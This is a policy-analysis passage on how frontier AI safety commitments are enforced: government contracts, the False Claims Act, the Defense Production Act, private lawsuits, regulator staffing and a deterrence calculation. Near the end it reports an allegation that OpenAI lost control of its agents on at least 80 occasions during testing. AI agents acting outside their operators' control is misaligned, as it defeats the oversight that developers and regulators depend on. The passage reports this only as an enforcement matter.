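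The Trump administration has used its purchasing power for other purposes. In a July 2025 executive order, President Trump told agencies to require truthful and ideologically neutral language models, and to make vendors pay for decommissioning a model if an agency ended the contract over a breach. In February 2026, the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic allow all lawful uses of its Claude models. After Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, Trump told agencies to stop using its products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors.

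Anthropic sued, claiming that the government was punishing it for its views. The department argued that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. In March, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the measures, finding that they were probably retaliation that violated the First Amendment. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under another statute while it considered the case.

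Officials may choose their suppliers, but they can't use contracts to punish protected speech. In this case they were also trying to remove a company's limits on its model rather than enforce a safety promise. An agency that wants to use contracts for safety would do better to publish the same terms for every vendor, which makes retaliation harder.

### False certifications

If a company falsely certifies to an agency that it follows its safety framework, the False Claims Act may apply. The act punishes anyone who knowingly, or with reckless disregard for the truth, submits a false claim for federal money. A company found liable owes three times the government's loss plus roughly $14,000 to $29,000 for each false claim. If an agency paid $50 million for a model because the vendor had falsely certified that outsiders had tested it, and a court treated the whole price as the loss, the company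 would owe $150 million in damages.

Employees can sue on the government's behalf and usually keep 15% to 30% of what it recovers. This raises p without adding to a regulator's staff, because an engineer who knows the company skipped a test has a financial reason to report it.

Under the False Claims Act, a false safety certification must have mattered to the government's decision to pay, as the Supreme Court held in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016). An agency would therefore weaken its own case if it kept paying after learning that a developer had skipped a safety test. No public case under the act seems to have concerned a frontier developer's safety promise. The nearest precedent may be a July 2025 settlement with Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines. Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with security weaknesses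 while claiming that its software met security standards.

### The Defense Production Act

The US government can also obtain information under the Defense Production Act of 1950. Section 705 lets the president demand reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony when this is necessary to administer the act. President Biden used it in an October 2023 order to make companies report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that the three states later adopted. The companies had to disclose the results of safety tests and how they protected the weights. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule.

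Section 705 covers only information, so an agency can't use it to hold back a model. The information must also serve the act's purposes, which centre on national defence. Critics objected that Biden had turned a law about military supply into general regulation of an industry. Anyone who wilfully refuses to comply faces a fine of at most $10,000, which is negligible for a large developer, and up to a year in prison, which may worry a manager more. The section lapses unless Congress periodically renews it.

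Another part of the act lets the government put its own orders ahead of other customers' orders. During the dispute in February 2026, Hegseth threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply Claude on the department's terms. It is doubtful that the power to prioritize its orders also lets the government demand a product the company doesn't sell.

### Private lawsuits

Injured people can sue without waiting for a regulator, and the sums can be much larger than a state fine. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, which is 1,500 times the maximum penalty for one violation of SB 53. But copyright law sets damages for each work even if the author can't prove a loss, and no comparable law does this for skipped safety tests.

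New York's and Illinois' frontier AI laws expressly create no private right to sue, and in California only the attorney general can recover the penalty. A company's failure to follow its own safety framework could still be evidence in an ordinary negligence case, because a jury may ask why the company skipped a precaution it had promised to take.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that the company cut planned safety testing for GPT-4o from months to a week so that it could launch before Google. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

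Plaintiffs like these must show that proper testing would have revealed the danger and that the company would then have prevented the injury. In a case about a cyberattack, the developer could also blame the person who used the model, and New York's act expressly preserves that defence.

### The people who do the enforcing

A regulator's staff and technical skill largely determine p. The European Commission said in 2025 that the AI Office employed more than 125 people, but their work also includes promoting AI research and use. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The 2026 amendments added to the office's work by making it responsible for many products that developers build on their own models. The Commission can buy some of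 the skill it lacks, and in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety.

Politics can lower p even if the office has enough staff. After the Commission fined Google €890 million under another technology law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. By early December, four months into that period, the Commission had opened no formal proceedings against a developer. That isn't unusually slow for the Commission, which opened its first Digital Services Act case, against X, in December 2023 and fined the company two years later.

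CAISI has no power to fine anyone, so it can raise p only by finding problems that other agencies act on. Its budget of about $10 million a year is a tenth of the gain in the example. If each specialist cost $300,000 a year, the entire budget would pay for 33 people, leaving nothing for computing.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced in 2025 that he would hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). His complaint against OpenAI lists eight lawyers besides himself. In Illinois, the fee that large developers pay goes to the emergency management agency, and the attorney general's office gets only the penalties. A contested case against a frontier developer could easily cost the office more than the $1 million it can win for a first violation.

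A company can use up an enforcer's time by answering slowly or incompletely, as Bonta alleges OpenAI has done. According to The Vanguard USA, his office says the company hasn't answered detailed questions about at least 80 occasions when it lost control of its agents during testing. OpenAI says it has cooperated. If Bonta is right, his staff have to spend months establishing basic facts before they can decide which incidents broke the law.

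California also depends on the industry it regulates. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites an August report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus. This gives state officials a reason to be lenient with both companies, although Bonta still sued OpenAI.

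When enforcement capacity is scarce, each company's risk also depends on what the others do. In a hypothetical case, ten developers could each gain $100 million from a breach and would each face a $600 million fine if the regulator won a case against them. The regulator can investigate two companies a year and wins three cases in five. If all ten break the rule and the regulator picks two at random, each has a 12% chance of being fined (p). That is below the 17% needed to deter them, so the breach is profitable on average. If only two break the rule and the regulator knows which, p rises to 60% and the breach is unprofitable on average. With enough staff for a third investigation, p would be 18% even if all ten broke the rule, which is just enough to make the breach unprofitable on average.
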